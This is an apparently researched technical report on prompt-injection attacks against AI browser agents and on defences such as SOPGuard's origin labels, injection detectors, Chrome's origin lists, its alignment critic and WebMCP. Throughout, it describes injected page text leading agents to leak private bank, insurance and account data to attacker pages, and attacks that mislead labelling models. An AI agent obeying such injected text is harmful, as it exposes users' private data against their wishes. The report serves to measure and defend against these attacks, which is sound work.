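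The passive test used only BrowserOS, with email, insurance and airline pages embedded in three kinds of receiving page. The violation rate was 1.00 for every combination and every model. The user's request covered the whole page and BrowserOS reads frames, so any agent that did the task properly would commit a violation. Four of the eight configurations that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested read no frames and would presumably have passed. Wang and colleagues observed no passive violations when the agent visited the source and receiving pages separately and neither contained an attacker's text, so the agents did not disclose remembered data unprompted.

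The rates were high but varied widely when the receiving page contained an attacker's text. The table shows four of the 50 combinations. Every browser in the table ran GPT-5.4 except Atlas, which ran GPT-5.5.

| Private data from → written to | VisualWebArena | SeeAct | BrowserOS | Comet | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop → Reddit | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bank → X | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
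| Insurer → Discord | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Bank → Google Forms | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 had the widest spread. It leaked data from a personnel portal to Reddit in 3 per cent of runs, but leaked to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten source categories. On the saved copies of real pages, its rates with the three models ranged from 40 to 100 per cent.

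Three runs provide very little evidence about any one combination, but the closed browsers' combined results are informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs, Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 100 of 150, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150. Google Forms received the data in 116 of 120 runs across the two products. A request for private details probably stands out less in a form than in a comment thread, because forms are meant to collect information.

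A low leak rate against one set of injections is weak evidence that an agent will resist another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw refusals in February and did not quickly find an injection that worked on Comet. A few months later, Wang and colleagues got data out of Comet in most runs without tuning their injected text to it. When the open-source systems faced a stronger set of attacks, the rate at which BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked insurance data to Reddit rose from 7 to 53 per cent.

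The older agents generally did worse. With GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct exceeded a rate of 0.8 on 32 of the 50 combinations and BrowserOS on 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the newer products' stronger safety measures. BrowserOS, for example, gives its model a standing warning about prompt injection.

### How SOPGuard follows the labels

The defence, SOPGuard, is an addition to BrowserOS that keeps a database alongside the agent's interaction history. Each entry has four parts:

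*e* = (*id*, *d*, *O*, *J*)

Here *id* is an identifier, *d* is the content, *O* is the set of origin labels showing where the content came from, and *J* lists the earlier entries from which the agent derived the content. Ordinary browser data has exactly one origin label, but an agent can merge text from several sites, so SOPGuard has to allow for more.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a new entry, with the page's origin as its only label and an empty *J*. When the agent produces a response, SOPGuard asks the model whether the response contains new data derived from existing entries, such as a sum or a summary, and which entries went into each item. The new item then receives all the labels of those entries:

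*O*(new) = the union of *O*(*j*) for every entry *j* in *J*

When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard looks the text up in the database. If no entry matches, it has the model work out the text's sources. SOPGuard then compares the text's labels with the origin of the receiving page. If any label differs, it pauses the action and shows the user a pop-up that names the origins involved, with Approve and Deny buttons. The agent writes the text only if the user approves.

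Suppose a user is planning a trip with friends. The agent reads a fare of £310 on an airline's site and a room price of £190 on a hotel's site, adds them up, and goes to enter the total in the group's notes on a third site. By then the database contains these entries:

| Entry | Content | Origin labels | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fare, £310 | Airline | – |
| 2 | Room, £190 | Hotel | – |
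| 3 | Total, £500 | Airline, hotel | 1 and 2 |

The figure £500 appears on neither site, so a search for copied text would not link it to either of them, but the database links it to both. Neither of its labels matches the notes site, so SOPGuard prompts the user first. It would also prompt the user if the agent tried to type the total into the airline's own site, because the hotel's label would not match. SOPGuard always prompts the user before text with two labels goes to any site.

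This condition is almost the same as Trail of Bits's rule, which requires the set of origins to be empty or contain only the receiving site. SOPGuard applies it to each piece of text instead of the whole chat, and asks for approval where Trail of Bits's rule would block. The agent could still type "see you on Friday" into the notes after reading both travel sites, because that sentence derives from neither. Text that comes only from the user's request has no labels, so it also passes.

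Wang and colleagues prefer asking the user to blocking the transfer, because users want many cross-site transfers. If the user approves, the agent's automated transfer becomes one the user has authorised, as with copying and pasting. The pop-up helps most when the transfer is clearly unrelated to the request, for example when the user asked for a reply to a comment and the bank appears in the pop-up. It would help less if the user had asked the agent to take something from the bank's site to that page, because a malicious transfer of some other item would involve the same two origins and the user might well approve it.

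Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues apply the check to tools that write text into a page, such as those that fill in a box, but describe no similar check for opening a web address. An address can also carry data to a site, and Trail of Bits counted any web request as a way for data to leave.

### Certainty and precision

Instead of asking the model, SOPGuard could give every new piece of text the labels of every site in the interaction history, since any of them might have influenced it. This rule would catch every flow if the history were complete, but it would also produce many false warnings. Suppose the user checks a bank balance and later asks the agent to answer a question on a forum, using only the forum thread. The reply would carry the bank's label, so SOPGuard would warn of a leak from the bank. Once the agent had visited two sites, everything it wrote would trigger a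 warning until the history was cleared, and the user would soon stop reading the warnings.

Researchers on information-flow control, the practice of labelling data and enforcing rules on where it may go, have long known about this problem. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call it label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state label explosion, in which every piece of data is labelled as "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

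Dividing the work among several agents, so that each sees less, can slow label creep without relying on a model's judgment. Gregory and colleagues simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents that passed labelled results to one another, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share fell when teams were larger and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But in some layouts the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the team's size, and labels still spread even in an ideal layout, with direct links exactly where the task needed them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to remove labels.

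SOPGuard's answer is not to put the unneeded labels on, and for that it relies on the model's account of its own sources. This greatly reduces false alarms, but a model can be wrong about where its output came from. Wang and colleagues measured how often. They had the agent read pages from 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 origins and then gave it three requests in a row, where later requests could build on earlier answers. Human annotators worked out the correct labels for each result, and the researchers scored the overlap between the correct set *O* and the model's set *O*′:

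overlap = |*O* ∩ *O*′| / |*O* ∪ *O*′|

A perfect answer scores 1. A model that attributes the £500 total only to the airline gives one of the two correct labels and scores 0.5. Across 100 cases for each number of origins, GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955, and o3 made no errors with up to six origins. GPT-5.4-mini averaged above 0.9 with up to eight. Labelling everything with every origin scored far lower for every number of origins.

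An average of 0.955 is good, but it still leaves errors. With two origins, it could mean that the model dropped one of the two labels in 9 cases out of 100. The score also treats missing and extra labels alike, although an extra label causes an unnecessary click while a missing one can let private data out. Wang and colleagues point out that not every missing label does harm. If the total lost its hotel label and went to the notes site, the airline label would still trigger the question. An error is dangerous when it leaves only the receiving site's label or no label at all.

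Other ways of choosing labels make different trade-offs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes finding the messages that influenced a response and generating the response again from those messages alone. The final text then can't copy anything from the messages left out, so the system can remove their labels with more confidence, though generating a second response takes extra computation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each source contributed. Somebody would then have to choose a threshold, which could miss sensitive data as short as a four-digit bank code because it contributes so little to the response.

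*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows some missed flows but limits how many. The tool reads the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each output word draws on each part of the input. It learns from labelled examples which inputs the output uses, and sets its threshold so that on average it misses no more than a chosen share of true flows. In a test on a small open model working as an agent under attack, it removed half the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9 per cent of true flows. A strict policy using the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls.

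Sightline takes at most a fifth of a second per call, while Xu and colleagues report that having a separate model judge each input takes about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds. Sightline needs access to a model's internals, though an open model can stand in for a closed one with little loss of accuracy. Its guarantee about missed flows holds only if the calls in use resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker who writes web pages has an incentive to make them unusual.

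Error rates of a few per cent seem normal for this kind of tracking. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which reconstructs where the data in an agent's actions came from after the run is over. In 400 purpose-built scenarios, it missed 6.5 per cent of the data flows, and about 8 per cent of the flows it reported were wrong. An auditor reviewing logs can tolerate these error rates, but a browser has less room for error because it has to decide before the text is sent.

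### Tests of SOPGuard

With SOPGuard installed, BrowserOS's violation rate fell to 0.00 in both the passive and the proactive tests. The passive result is hard to reconcile with the published design. According to Wang and colleagues, each reading tool labels what it reads with the origin of the current page. Text from an embedded frame would then get the outer page's label, and the agent could write it into the outer page without SOPGuard intervening. Since the measured rate is zero, the software presumably treats frames separately, but anyone rebuilding SOPGuard from the paper would have to add that step.

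SOPGuard had little effect on ordinary work. Wang and colleagues compared BrowserOS with and without it on three general benchmarks for web agents and on 100 harmless tasks from SOPBench, five times each. No difference in the scores was statistically significant. Five repetitions can't rule out a small loss, but the largest gap between the averages was about one percentage point, and the version with SOPGuard scored higher. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 per cent longer with SOPGuard, which in the worst case was 58 seconds instead of 55.

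These comparisons leave out the cost of the extra model queries, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest open models as a cheaper way to run the labelling, but warn that SOPGuard may not work as well with smaller or weaker models, given that GPT-5.4-mini labelled data less accurately.

The more serious limitation is that the model choosing the labels reads the same untrusted pages as the agent. An attacker could put text on a receiving page to mislead both the agent and the labelling model, so that bank data ends up with only the receiving page's label. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases. Their basic attacks barely raised the violation rate, and stronger ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. They give two reasons. The stolen text often matches an existing database entry exactly, in which case SOPGuard looks up the label without using the model.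 Otherwise, the attacker has to use the same text to mislead the model about both the task and the labels.

They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, including attacks on results the agent derives before it reaches the receiving page. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from live websites and replayed them against seven models acting as agents. Unchanged, the injections worked on at most 4 per cent of tasks. After the researchers adapted them to each model, they worked on 31 per cent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 95 per cent for other models. None of those agents used SOPGuard, but the gap shows how far tests with a fixed set of attacks can understate what a persistent attacker achieves.

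### Detecting injected text instead

A browser could also try to recognise the attacker's text and refuse to work on pages that contain it, without tracking data. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on their five categories of receiving page, using 100 pages with injected text and 100 clean pages in each category. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the categories.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
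|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

WebSentinel, which some of the same researchers built, caught nearly every attack but flagged 44 per cent of clean forms. DataSentinel raised no false alarms on X but missed every attack there. No detector kept both false alarms and missed attacks low in every test, and none could detect passive violations, because these involve no injected text.

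These rates depend heavily on the test pages. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports low false-alarm rates for its own detector, but on SOPBench the detector flagged at least a quarter of the clean pages in every category. In *WARD*'s test, BrowseSafe missed about 81 per cent of attacks and raised no false alarms, a different balance from the one in the table. SOPBench's design may contribute to these differences, because its clean pages came from the real web while most of its attacked pages were synthetic, so the two groups differ in more than the injection.

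Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by pairing each attacked page with a clean copy of itself. They also tested newer models as detectors. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages, depending on the input format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4 to 5 per cent but, judging by its published accuracy, missed roughly a fifth of the attacks. A small model trained on the paired pages did best, wrongly flagging 1.35 to 7.40 per cent of clean pages. Its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it may do less well on other pages. The team includes researchers from Perplexity, which makes Comet.

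Even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is awkward for an agent that reads many pages. If the errors were independent, a task that involved reading ten pages would raise at least one false alarm about 40 per cent of the time.

Recognising an injection doesn't ensure that a model will resist it. Chen and colleagues asked each model to classify a page and, separately, to do a task on the same page. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed the injected text, the same model flagged the page as an attack in the classification task. SOPGuard's main advantage over detection is that its check, made when the agent writes data, doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything.

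### Where origin labels fall short

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran SOPGuard's check with five newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They built 28 linked websites with 56 attacks and 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. SOPBench had no harmless tasks that required such transfers, so its utility scores could not measure how much the questions hinder a user who wants one.

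Between 53.2 and 73.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The test was deliberately harsh. In most attacks, once the attacker's instructions reached the model, the testers replaced its next actions with the ones the attacker wanted. The figures therefore show how many attacks SOPGuard lets through when the model is completely fooled, not how often a real model would be fooled. Even so, SOPGuard cut the success rate of injected instructions from 98 to 59 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

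Most of the rest fell outside what SOPGuard checks. Twenty-six of the 56 attacks stayed within one origin, and half of the 56 aimed to cause an unwanted action, such as a purchase, rather than a leak. One attack used a direct message on a social network to make the agent copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so their labels matched. SOPGuard did not prompt the user, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

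SOPGuard made the opposite error on a harmless task. The user wanted the agent to check a loudspeaker discount against the normal price on another site, so the agent had to type the product's name into that site's search box. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the name was not private. Such interruptions were uncommon overall, at 0.22 approvals per completed task. But an origin label records only where text came from, not whether it is private, and one site can hold both a recovery address and a public profile.

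Zverev and colleagues propose an alternative, SPIDES, in which the operators of trusted sites label individual parts of their pages. Each label states whether the operator vouches for the content and which origins may receive it. The software hides untrusted or private parts from the agent behind placeholders. If the agent asks to see a hidden part, its later actions come under tighter rules. SPIDES blocked every attack in the test and completed between 67 and 86 per cent of the harmless tasks, depending on the model, but it needed 1.84 approvals per completed task. The testers also assumed that users can always tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but real users of either system will sometimes approve unsafe requests.

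The finer labels also require work from every participating site. They are part of the page, so an advertising script that runs with the site's origin can rewrite them, including a label that marks a stranger's comment as untrusted. Zverev and colleagues leave attacks through compromised scripts to other defences. SOPGuard's coarser labels avoid this weakness because the browser works out a page's origin from its address, and the page's scripts cannot change that address to another site's.

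## Chrome's limits on the sites an agent may read and act on

SOPGuard checks text when the agent is about to write it into a page. In Google's design for Gemini in Chrome, the browser makes its main decision earlier, when a site first comes up in a task. Chrome keeps a list of the sites the agent may use for that task and blocks all others, regardless of what the agent would do there. Parker described the design in December 2025, weeks before Google released auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini click and type in web pages.

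### Readable and writable origins

Under the full design of what Google calls Agent Origin Sets, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list, and it may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. The browser can enforce the reading limit by never sending the model content from an origin on neither list. The limit also covers iframes, so an agent on a shop's page would see the shop's products but not a banner advertisement from another company's unlisted site, and an injection in the advertisement would never reach the model.

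Let *R* be the set of origins the agent may read and *W* the set it may act on. Every origin in *W* is also in *R*. Even if an attacker controls the model completely, the lists let the agent carry data only from an origin in *R* to an origin in *W*, which leaves this many routes between different origins:

routes = |*W*| × (|*R*| − 1)

If an agent can read three origins and write to only one of them, data can move between origins by two routes, and this rises to six if the agent can write to all three. The lists don't limit what data can move along a permitted route.

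The planner, the model that plans the agent's steps, can propose an origin but cannot approve it. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. Google keeps untrusted web content away from that function, so a malicious page might get the planner to propose opening the user's webmail but cannot pass its own text to the gating function. The user can also share an open page with the agent. The planner may use that page's content but still needs the gating function's approval for any other origin.

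When the planner tries to open a page on a new origin, a language model judges whether the origin is relevant before Chrome starts loading the page. Chrome makes the same check if a page sends the tab to a new origin. Because a web address can carry data to a site, Chrome also applies a fixed check that restricts model-written addresses to known, public ones.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Google determines relevance, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Hiding web text from the gate removes the most direct attack, but the gate still has to interpret the user's request, which may be vague. A request for the cheapest T-shirt on the web makes almost any shop relevant, including one an attacker has set up.

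### A shopping task under these rules

Parker illustrates the design with an agent that buys a T-shirt. Suppose the user also wants the agent to check a review site first, and a customer review on the shop's page contains injected text. The published rules would apply as follows.

| What the agent tries to do | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the review site | Relevance check | Allowed, for reading only |
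| Read an advertisement in an iframe there | Origin is on neither list | Refused |
| Open the shop and put a shirt in the cart | Relevance check, then a check on each action | Allowed |
| Open the user's webmail, because of the injected text | Relevance check | Refused |
| Post a comment on the review site | Origin is read-only | Refused |
| Add a gift card to the cart, because of the injected text | Check on each action | Refused, if the checking model notices |
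| Log in to the shop with a saved password | Confirmation | Sent to the user |
| Pay for the order | Confirmation | Sent to the user |

The origin lists don't prevent the gift card purchase, because the agent is supposed to act on the shop's site. If the shop sends customers to a separate payment company, that company's origin must also pass the relevance check.

Parker writes that Google began with a simpler version of these rules that tracks only the read-writable set. Without a separate read-only list, Chrome would have no way to let the agent read the review site but not comment there. Chrome might also let the model see the advertisement.

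### The User Alignment Critic

The User Alignment Critic, a second model built with Gemini, checks each action the planner proposes before Chrome carries it out. It checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. A variant of the critic performs the relevance check for new origins. When the critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

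The critic receives metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a page cannot reach it directly. Google drew partly on the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model can act but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but cannot act. Chrome's planner both reads pages and proposes actions, and only the critic and the gate are kept from reading the pages.

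An attacker who has fooled the planner still indirectly influences what the critic receives, because the planner writes its proposal after reading the page. Google has not published what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's label or the words the agent is about to type, some of it may come from the attacker.

Withholding the page from the critic also limits what it can catch. Adding a black T-shirt to the cart fits the user's request whether the shirt costs £15 or £150, and the critic may not have the price. The closest published test is of the guardrail by Lee, Keum and colleagues, in which a second model also checked each action. The guardrail stopped every attack they tried, but BrowserOS completed fewer tasks with it. Neither result applies to Chrome, because the guardrail also kept page content from the planner, and Chrome's planner reads pages.

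### Confirmations and threat detection

Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and sites with medical records, and before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions.

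The wording is weaker for that last group because recognising a consequential action can require judging what the page will do. A button marked "Continue" may lead to another form or place the order. Chrome looks up sensitive sites in a fixed list, so whether a bank or clinic triggers the question depends only on whether it is listed.

A classifier scans every page the agent sees for injected instructions, in parallel with the planner. If it flags content as deliberately targeting the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker concedes that the classifier cannot flag everything. Google has published no error rates for it, and none of the five detectors that Wang and colleagues tested kept both missed attacks and false alarms low.

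### Deterministic and probabilistic guardrails

In June 2026, Chrome for Developers published advice for people who build their own browser agents, for example as extensions. It recommends many of the same defences and divides them into deterministic guardrails, which always give the same result for the same input, and probabilistic guardrails, which depend on a language model whose responses vary.

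| Guardrail | Kind | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting origins | Deterministic | The agent stays within the list | Attacks on listed sites, or a bad choice of sites |
| Limiting input size | Deterministic | The agent rejects overlong tool results | A short injection |
| Asking the user | Deterministic | The action waits for an answer | The user approves a harmful action |
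| Marking untrusted text | Probabilistic | Nothing about the model's behaviour | The model follows the text anyway |
| Classifiers | Probabilistic | Nothing about a new attack | Missed attacks and false alarms |
| Critics | Probabilistic | Nothing about a particular action | A harmful action that looks suitable |

Chrome for Developers advises rejecting oversized tool results. More untrusted text gives an attacker more opportunity to manipulate the model, and a model close to its maximum input may lose information or reason less well.

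Spotlighting, the marking of untrusted text, comes in two strengths. A developer can put tags around the text, which adds little overhead and is easy to read when debugging. But an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the text, making whatever follows appear to be outside the marked part. The model may also mistake something else for the end of the marked part.

The stronger method is Base64, which encodes every three bytes of text as four plain characters, making the text a third longer. A closing tag in the attacker's text becomes part of the encoded string and no longer works as a tag, so it stays clear where the untrusted text begins and ends. But the model has to decode the text to use it, and could still follow any injected instruction it contains. The developer therefore has to tell the model to decode the text only for inspection and never to obey it.

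One measure that Chrome for Developers lists as deterministic has a similar problem. A site can use a WebMCP hint to warn that one of its tools returns untrusted content, and Chrome for Developers advises developers to instruct the model to heed that hint. Software can read the hint reliably, but the measure works only if the model follows the instruction.

Classifiers can scan the page and the tool descriptions before the agent calls a tool, and scan the result afterwards. If a classifier finds an injection in the result, the software returns an error to the agent instead of the result. A critic can compare the user's request with the tool's name and the data the agent is about to send. Chrome for Developers also suggests using critics to ensure that a tool receives personal data only when it needs it, which origin lists and origin labels cannot determine.

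Chrome uses a fixed rule to enforce the list of origins an agent may read and act on, but a language model decides which origins belong on it. Chrome can therefore guarantee that the agent stays within the list, but not that the list is right. A company building an agent for a single job, such as collecting invoices from five suppliers, could avoid that uncertainty by writing the list by hand. A handwritten list wouldn't work for a general browser agent because nobody knows in advance which sites its users will need.

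### Limiting sites or checking transfers

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a claim on an insurer's site and then post a general question about such claims on a forum. Chrome's lists would include both sites because both are relevant, and the agent could write on the forum. If injected text on the forum asked for the user's policy number, the lists would allow the transfer. SOPGuard would find the insurer's label on the number and ask the user whether to allow it.

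If the injected text instead sent the agent to an unrelated shop to place an order, Chrome's gate would work better than SOPGuard. The gate should block the shop from opening, while SOPGuard checks text that the agent writes and could miss an order that needs only clicks. Neither design's origin rules would stop an attack that stays on one permitted site. In one such attack, Zverev and colleagues had an agent copy a private recovery address into a public profile.

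Published tests cover SOPGuard but not Chrome's origin lists. Wang and colleagues measured no violations with SOPGuard on their benchmark and a small increase in running time, but more than half of the attacks in Zverev and colleagues' harsher test got past it. Wang and colleagues' benchmark would reveal little about Chrome's lists, because in each attack the user asks for work on both the source page and the receiving page, so a correct relevance check would admit both. Any protection would have to come from the critic, the classifier or the planner's own resistance to the attack. Removing the first site from the list after the agent finishes its work there would not help much, because what the agent read may remain in its interaction history.

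### The gate in Chrome's code

Part of the gate is public. Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, includes the code that runs when an agent's tab is about to move to another address. It makes its checks in this order:

1. If the user's employer has explicitly allowed or blocked the address, Chrome follows that policy.
2. A fixed safety list can then allow or block the move.
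3. Chrome allows any other move within the current origin.
4. If the destination is a sensitive site, Chrome asks the user, unless the user has already approved that origin.
5. Chrome allows an origin that the agent has already used in the task, or that the server has told it to use.
6. For any other new origin, Chrome allows the move, asks the user or asks the server, depending on its settings.

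By default, Chromium turns on the sensitive-site question but leaves the last check off, so a move to an unfamiliar, non-sensitive origin goes ahead. Comments in Chromium's code also describe a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome queries the server about the new origin but only logs the answer. Google can vary these settings between groups of users, so a particular copy of Chrome may behave differently.

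The default may matter little for addresses that the planner chooses, because the server could check their relevance before telling the browser to visit them. It matters more for links and redirects that lead somewhere unexpected. In either case, the code for judging relevance is not in the browser. Parker said an advantage of the design was that people could audit the design within the browser, but they can audit only the enforcement from this code.

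This gate checks the tab's address, not the iframes inside the page. A separate Chromium setting hides iframes in the agent's screenshots, but it is part of a screenshot method that is off by default. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini read iframes from other origins, which is consistent with Parker's account of a first version without a read-only list. The finding does not prove that the list was missing, because the frames contained information the user had asked for, so a relevance check might have allowed them.

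### Changes and measurements during 2026

In January, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team hoped to share more details as it released the defences. Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, published in April, reports that Google was tuning the defences on real use of auto browse and had built more sets of test attacks, but it gives no results.

Google opened auto browse to eligible users of Workspace, its office software, in the United States. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October it was also available to paying subscribers in India. At the end of July, Google connected another of its agents, Gemini Spark, to Chrome. According to *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026), Spark can use logged-in accounts and saved credentials with the user's permission, but it still needs approval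 for sensitive actions.

Google restated the design in August in *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), which describes the critic, the limit to relevant origins and the confirmations, but does not mention a separate read-only list. Google has therefore not publicly confirmed that the two-list design has replaced the simpler one. Berschadski also says that the critic is part of auto browse, but does not say whether it covers Spark.

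Chrome's history now marks background pages that the agent opened. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* that Google was testing a tab that logs actions such as downloads and password fills. These records can help a user discover a bad action afterwards, but they do not prevent it.

Google tests the defences internally with automated systems that build malicious sites, concentrating on user posts, advertisements and attacks that could cause lasting harm. Its engineers judge each change by how often the attacks succeed, but Google has not published that rate. It offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* reports a 50 per cent reduction in unauthorised AI data transfers, but that figure concerns a paid product for companies, not the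 origin limits.

No published measurement shows how often Chrome's gate admits the wrong site, how often the critic approves a harmful action, or how many legitimate tasks the two together block. In outside tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded whether Gemini did something at least once, not how often. Zenity's August demonstrations, which according to Callahan compromised Gemini among other agents, also show that an attack can work, but not how often it succeeds.

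## WebMCP's rules for tools that pages offer to agents

Chrome's lists limit which sites an agent may use, but on each site the agent still has to operate a page built for people. To search a shop's site, it finds the search box, types a query, presses a button and reads the results, and it can go wrong at any of these steps. WebMCP lets the shop offer its search as a tool that the agent calls directly. A tool is a function with a name, a description and an input format. The name WebMCP comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools on servers, but WebMCP tools run in the open web page.

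A site's programmers can register a tool from a script or add a few attributes to an ordinary HTML form, which the browser then turns into a tool. Other companies can also supply tools. *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, from the web-delivery company Cloudflare, describes a switch that adds tools to a customer's site without the customer writing any code.

### A draft that is still changing

*WebMCP* is a draft specification from W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, with editors from Microsoft and Google. It is not a W3C standard and is not on the track to become one.

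In February 2026, Chrome's developers announced that WebMCP was available for testing behind a setting in version 146. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) then proposed an origin trial, in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature with their ordinary visitors. A reviewer approved the trial in May for versions 149 to 156, and the developers estimated that WebMCP would ship in version 157. As of November 26, Google's guide to the interface, *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), still linked to the trial and warned that WebMCP might change, although the guide already covered features for versions 159 and 160. Microsoft ran a separate trial in Edge, listed as ending on November 17.

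As of August, W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not formally responded to the WebMCP proposal, according to the meeting minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The WebDX Community Group's *document.modelContext* reports that at least one browser vendor opposes the proposal in its current form.

The interface also moved from `navigator.modelContext` in the spring drafts to `document.modelContext` in Chrome's current guide. The old location was awkward because a `navigator` object can outlast a page. A new frame first holds an empty page, and if the next page is from the same origin, it reuses the same `navigator`. Farolino (2026), who works on WebMCP at Google, pointed out in May that the browser would have to reset the interface at that moment, because each set of tools belongs to a single document. Attaching the interface to the document removes the need for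 that reset.

### A catalogue search from registration to result

Suppose a shop at `https://shop.example` registers a tool for searching its catalogue. The registration would contain the following.

| Part | In this example | What the browser requires |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `search_catalogue` | 1 to 128 letters, digits, underscores, hyphens or full stops, and not already in use in the document |
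| Description | Finds products by keyword and maximum price | Some text |
| Input format | Keywords as text, price as a number | A structure that the browser can convert to JSON, a standard text format for data |
| Function | Sends the query to the shop's server and returns the matches | A function |
| Hints | Read-only | Nothing, since hints are optional |
| `exposedTo` | Empty | Only secure origins, if any |

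The browser keeps a tool registry for each document, which is a page loaded in a tab or frame. When the shop's script registers the search tool, the browser runs the checks in the table and adds the tool to the registry. It then notifies the documents allowed to see the tool that the list has changed.

With a tool registry in the browser, developers don't need to replace the registration function with their own version to keep track of tools. Farolino told the group in March, according to W3C, that they would probably do so if browsers left the listing of tools to pages.

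The user now asks the browser's agent for walking boots under £80. This agent runs outside the page, so it does not use the page's script interface. Under the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, the browser makes an "observation", a snapshot of the tools in every frame of the tab, often with a screenshot or the page's structure. The browser is expected to pass on each tool's origin so that the model can distinguish tools from different parties, but the draft leaves the format to the browser. Some pages register their tools only after fetching data from a server. From Chrome 160, such a page can ask agents to wait for up to ten seconds.

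The model picks `search_catalogue` and supplies the keywords "walking boots" and the price 80. The browser passes these to the page, where the function runs as an ordinary script with the user's login. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* points out that the server applies the same permission checks as it would if the user had clicked. The function returns a list of boots, which the browser passes to the agent. The list becomes part of the agent's interaction history, next to whatever the agent has read on other sites.

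The browser requires each tool to have a description but does not check whether it is true. A tool described as "finds products" could also empty the cart or place an order, because any script on the page can do that. The agent chooses tools by their descriptions, so it depends on the honesty of whoever wrote them.

A script can withdraw a tool it registered, which removes the tool from the list, but a call already in progress runs to the end. Klepper and Beaufort explain that this prevents side effects when parts of a page load and unload. When the page navigates, however, Chrome cancels any calls its own agent has made there, according to a comment in Chromium's code.

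### Which documents may use the interface

WebMCP works only in secure contexts, which in practice means pages loaded over `https`, so that an attacker on the network cannot rewrite the shop's tools. Any other origin that the shop allows to use a tool must meet the same condition.

Chrome's second rule required an origin-isolated document, one that cannot loosen its own origin through `document.domain`, a long-standing browser feature. For example, a page at `www.example.org` can embed a media player from `media.example.org`, which is a different origin. If scripts on both pages set `document.domain` to `example.org`, each page can access the other's contents. Chromium's *document.domain Setting is Deprecated* describes this use and recommends that the two pages exchange messages instead.

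Setting `document.domain` would undermine the checks on tools. Suppose the page at `www.example.org` registers a tool for its own origin only and then sets `document.domain`. Scripts from the media player can now reach into the page and use the tool, although the registry still shows the page's initial origin. Chrome disabled WebMCP in any document where `document.domain` still worked. In August 2026, Chrome for Developers said the purpose of this rule was to keep the document's origin stable for as long as the tool exists. A page can ask for isolation when it loads, and WHATWG specifies that setting `document.domain` then does nothing.

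A test in *WebMCP*, part of the web-platform-tests collection that browser makers share, covers this rule. The test page has `document.domain` enabled and contains a form marked up as a tool. To pass, the browser must not register the form and must refuse the page's request for a list of tools.

Google may since have relaxed the rule. The October version of the Chrome for Developers overview has no section on origin isolation, and a recent web-platform-tests list of WebMCP script tests includes none on `document.domain`. Neither change came with an explanation. Chrome had planned to turn off `document.domain` by default for all pages, which would leave few documents for the rule to exclude.

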